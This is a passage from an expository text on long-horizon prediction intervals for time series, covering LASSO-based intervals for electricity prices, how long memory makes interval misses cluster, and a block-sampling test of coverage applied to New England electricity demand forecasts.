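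Pooling countries helps less than the number of series suggests, because shared shocks such as the world wars and the inflation of the 1970s can lower the median coverage of all 92 series at once. The differences in coverage between methods are more reliable than the coverage levels themselves, since every method faced the same outcomes. We can be fairly confident that assuming independence gives the worst coverage, but not that the intervals with an unknown d have a true coverage of 58% rather than 68%. Each series has up to ten separate forecasts at 10 years and up to four at 25 years, so those results deserve more weight.

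### Electricity prices over seventeen weeks

Forecasters often have information beyond the series' own past. Karmakar, Chudý and Wu (2021), in *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates*, extended the percentile method to regressions with hundreds of predictors. They first regress the series on the predictors, then build the interval from averages of the residuals. To avoid fitting noise, they estimate the regression with the LASSO, which shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero.

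Coverage depends on the estimator. In simulations with 319 predictors, a year of hourly data and heavy-tailed, long-memory errors, nominal 90% intervals for a four-week average covered 53% of outcomes with ordinary least squares and 82% with the LASSO. A probable reason is that, with so many predictors, least squares fits some of the slow swings in the errors, so the residuals vary too little, which makes the intervals too narrow.

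They then forecast the average price of electricity in Germany and Austria over the first 1 to 17 weeks of 2014, using models fitted to hourly prices from 2013. Their predictors were daily and weekly cycles, indicators for weekends, and 151 series of local temperature and wind speed. Since the future weather was unknown, they used the average weather for the same hour in earlier years. Prices had dropped in December 2013, so they gave recent observations more weight.

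Karmakar and colleagues judged from plots that their own intervals and Müller and Watson's enlarged intervals both performed well for the full 17 weeks, and that their own were narrower. Intervals from exponential smoothing became too wide, a neural network's forecasts were biased, and an autoregressive model with weather data did worst, partly because its intervals were too narrow.

This is a useful demonstration but weak evidence about coverage. There is only one forecast date, and the 17 outcomes are averages of the same few months of prices, so a method that is right at 16 weeks will usually be right at 17. The paper also compares four versions of its method on these months before comparing the best one with competing methods. Only the version with the separate local weather series avoided a bias at the end of the period, and a forecaster in December 2013 could not have known this.

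### Why misses cluster

Realized coverage can stay far from the nominal level even over thousands of non-overlapping outcomes when nothing is wrong with the intervals. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, studied how much coverage varies for split conformal intervals. The forecaster sets the margin once, from n past errors, then counts how many of the next m outcomes fall inside the intervals.

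Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero and long memory. When a slow swing carries them well above or below zero, outcomes often fall outside the interval on that side, so misses come in runs. Misses are rarer than usual when the swing is close to zero.

The correlation between misses is weaker than the correlation between errors because the direction of the swing makes no difference. If two errors k steps apart have a correlation of ρ(k), the correlation between the corresponding misses of a 90% interval is approximately

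0.64 ρ(k)²

When errors have a correlation of 0.5, misses have a correlation of about 0.16. Under long-range dependence, ρ(k) decays like k^(2H − 2), so the correlation between misses decays like k^(4H − 4). The correlations between misses have a finite sum only if this exponent is below −1, or equivalently if H is below 0.75. Below that threshold, the errors can have long memory while the misses have only short memory, as with the squared forecast errors discussed earlier.

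If H is below 0.75, realized coverage is approximately normal in large samples, and its standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations. If H is above 0.75, coverage is not normal, however long the record, and its standard deviation shrinks more slowly, like n^(2H − 2) when the calibration and test periods grow together. With H = 0.9 this is n^(−0.2), so halving the standard deviation takes 32 times as much data. If H is exactly 0.75, coverage is still approximately normal in large samples, but its standard deviation shrinks slightly more slowly than under independence.

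The proof also gives a simple way to understand a shortfall. For H of 0.75 or more, realized coverage differs from 90% by approximately

0.17 × (mean squared error in calibration − mean squared error in testing) / σ²

where σ² is the variance of a single error. If the squared errors are larger in the test period by 10% of σ², coverage will be about 1.7 points below nominal. Under strong long memory, two adjacent periods can easily differ by this much, even if each lasts for many thousands of steps.

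The next table gives the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of realized coverages in simulations by Zhai and colleagues. The nominal coverage is 90%, and the calibration and test periods are equally long. The first row is the standard calculation for independent errors.

| Errors | 4,096 values in each period | 65,536 values | 1,048,576 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.6 points | 0.65 points | 0.16 points |
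| H = 0.6 | 5.8 points | 1.5 points | 0.39 points |
| H = 0.75 | 10.9 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| H = 0.9 | 25.7 points | 16.3 points | 9.7 points |

With H = 0.9 and more than a million values in each period, the range runs from 84.3% to 94.0%. Under independence it would run from 89.9% to 90.1%. That many hourly observations would cover about 120 years, so most series are too short to measure coverage accurately under such strong memory.

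Misses can also cluster without long memory. Under short-range dependence, the standard error of realized coverage is a constant times √(1/n + 1/m), where the constant depends on the correlations between misses at all lags. Even a very long test cannot make up for a margin set from few errors. Zhai and colleagues simulated two models in which successive values are uncorrelated but large values of either sign tend to follow large ones. The standard deviation of realized coverage was 1.4 times the value for independent observations in one model and 2.0 times in the other. A test that assumed independence wrongly rejected correct intervals 16% and 32% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The usual check of residual autocorrelations would not detect this clustering in either model.

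The threshold of 0.75 depends on the errors being symmetric around the forecast. If the forecast is biased, misses have the same memory as the errors, just as squared errors do, so they have long memory for any H above 0.5. The standard deviation of realized coverage should then shrink only like n^(H − 1). Zhai and colleagues discuss skewed errors, which have the same effect, but do not prove a full result for them. Since a forecaster has to estimate the mean, some bias is normal, so coverage may vary more in practice than in the table.

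### Block sampling

To test whether a realized coverage of, say, 85% is compatible with a true coverage of 90%, one needs to know how much it varies by chance. A standard approach estimates the variance from the sample autocorrelations of the hits and misses up to some maximum lag. Another, the moving-block bootstrap, joins random blocks of past errors into artificial series and measures the coverage in each. Both miss the dependence at long lags. Zhai and colleagues instead use block sampling, which repeats the whole coverage test on short stretches of the calibration record:

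1. Take b consecutive errors and set the margin from them. The authors choose b = n^(2/3), about 10,000 for a million errors.
2. Measure the coverage on the errors that immediately follow, keeping the same ratio of test to calibration length as in the real test. Record the difference from 90%.
3. Move forward one step and repeat, until the stretches reach the end of the calibration record.
4. Estimate H by comparing the sums of errors over blocks of two lengths, one twice the other. The average squared sum grows by a factor of 2^(2H) when the length doubles.
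5. Use this estimate to scale the differences down to the length of the real test. With a million errors and H = 0.9, one multiplies them by about 0.40. Under independence the factor would be 0.10.
6. Reject a true coverage of 90% if the difference in the real test lies outside the middle 95% of the scaled differences.

Each short stretch comes from the actual record, so its dependence is intact. The scaled differences have the right shape even when the distribution is not normal, and the forecaster does not need to know whether the exponent is above or below 0.75.

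The table shows how often each test wrongly rejected correct intervals when H was 0.9. The intended rate is 5%.

| Values in each period | Block sampling | Moving-block bootstrap | Variance from autocorrelations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 13.9% | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| 65,536 | 7.9% | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| 1,048,576 | 5.7% | 44.4% | 43.8% |

The standard tests get worse with more data because they assume that uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, and so understate the uncertainty by a growing factor. But with H = 0.6, where that assumption is correct in the limit, all three tests reject between 5% and 6% of the time in the longest records.

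Block sampling also needs a lot of data, as the 13.9% in the first row shows, so it is of little use for annual series. With 150 years of errors, b would be 28, and the record would hold only two separate pairs of 28-year calibration and test periods. The theory requires stationary errors with mean zero and, for its long-memory part, normally distributed errors. It covers intervals for single values with a fixed margin, so it does not directly apply to the 25-year and 50-year averages above, whose overlap adds further dependence between misses. The same caution applies to those averages, though. For example, the standard error of 3 points for the Treasury bill test was calculated as if half-years were independent, and it is too small if misses clustered in the decades when interest rates were most volatile.

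### Electricity demand in New England

Zhai and colleagues applied block sampling to the hourly forecasts of electricity demand that New England's grid operator publishes a day ahead. They used data from 2023 to correct the forecasts for regular errors by hour, type of day and season. They then used the errors in 2024 to set a nominal 90% interval, which extended 549 megawatts on either side of the forecast. In 2025, the intervals contained 7,987 of 8,758 outcomes, or 91.2%.

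If the errors were independent and the true coverage were 90%, 95% of realized coverages would lie between 89.1% and 90.9%. A test that assumes independence rejects a true coverage of 90%, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the operator might conclude that the intervals are too wide. Block sampling gives a range from 84.4% to 93.5% and a p-value of 0.56, so the coverage above 90% could easily be due to chance.

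The corrected errors appear to have long memory, but its strength is uncertain. Detrended fluctuation analysis of 280 overlapping windows, each about twelve weeks long, gave estimates of H between 0.52 and 0.68, with a median of 0.63. The estimate within the block-sampling procedure corresponds to H = 0.87, which is above the 0.75 threshold, while the window estimates are all below it. The block-sampling estimate may be higher because it assumes the errors have mean zero, so any remaining bias in the forecasts would raise it. By a rough calculation, scaling the block results with H = 0.63 instead would narrow the range to between about 87.2% and 91.7%. The observed 91.2% would still be inside that range, but much closer to its upper edge.

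Failing to reject 90% coverage is not strong evidence that the intervals are well calibrated. The range from block sampling is so wide that intervals with true coverage of 87% or 93% would usually pass the same test, even after a year of hourly outcomes.
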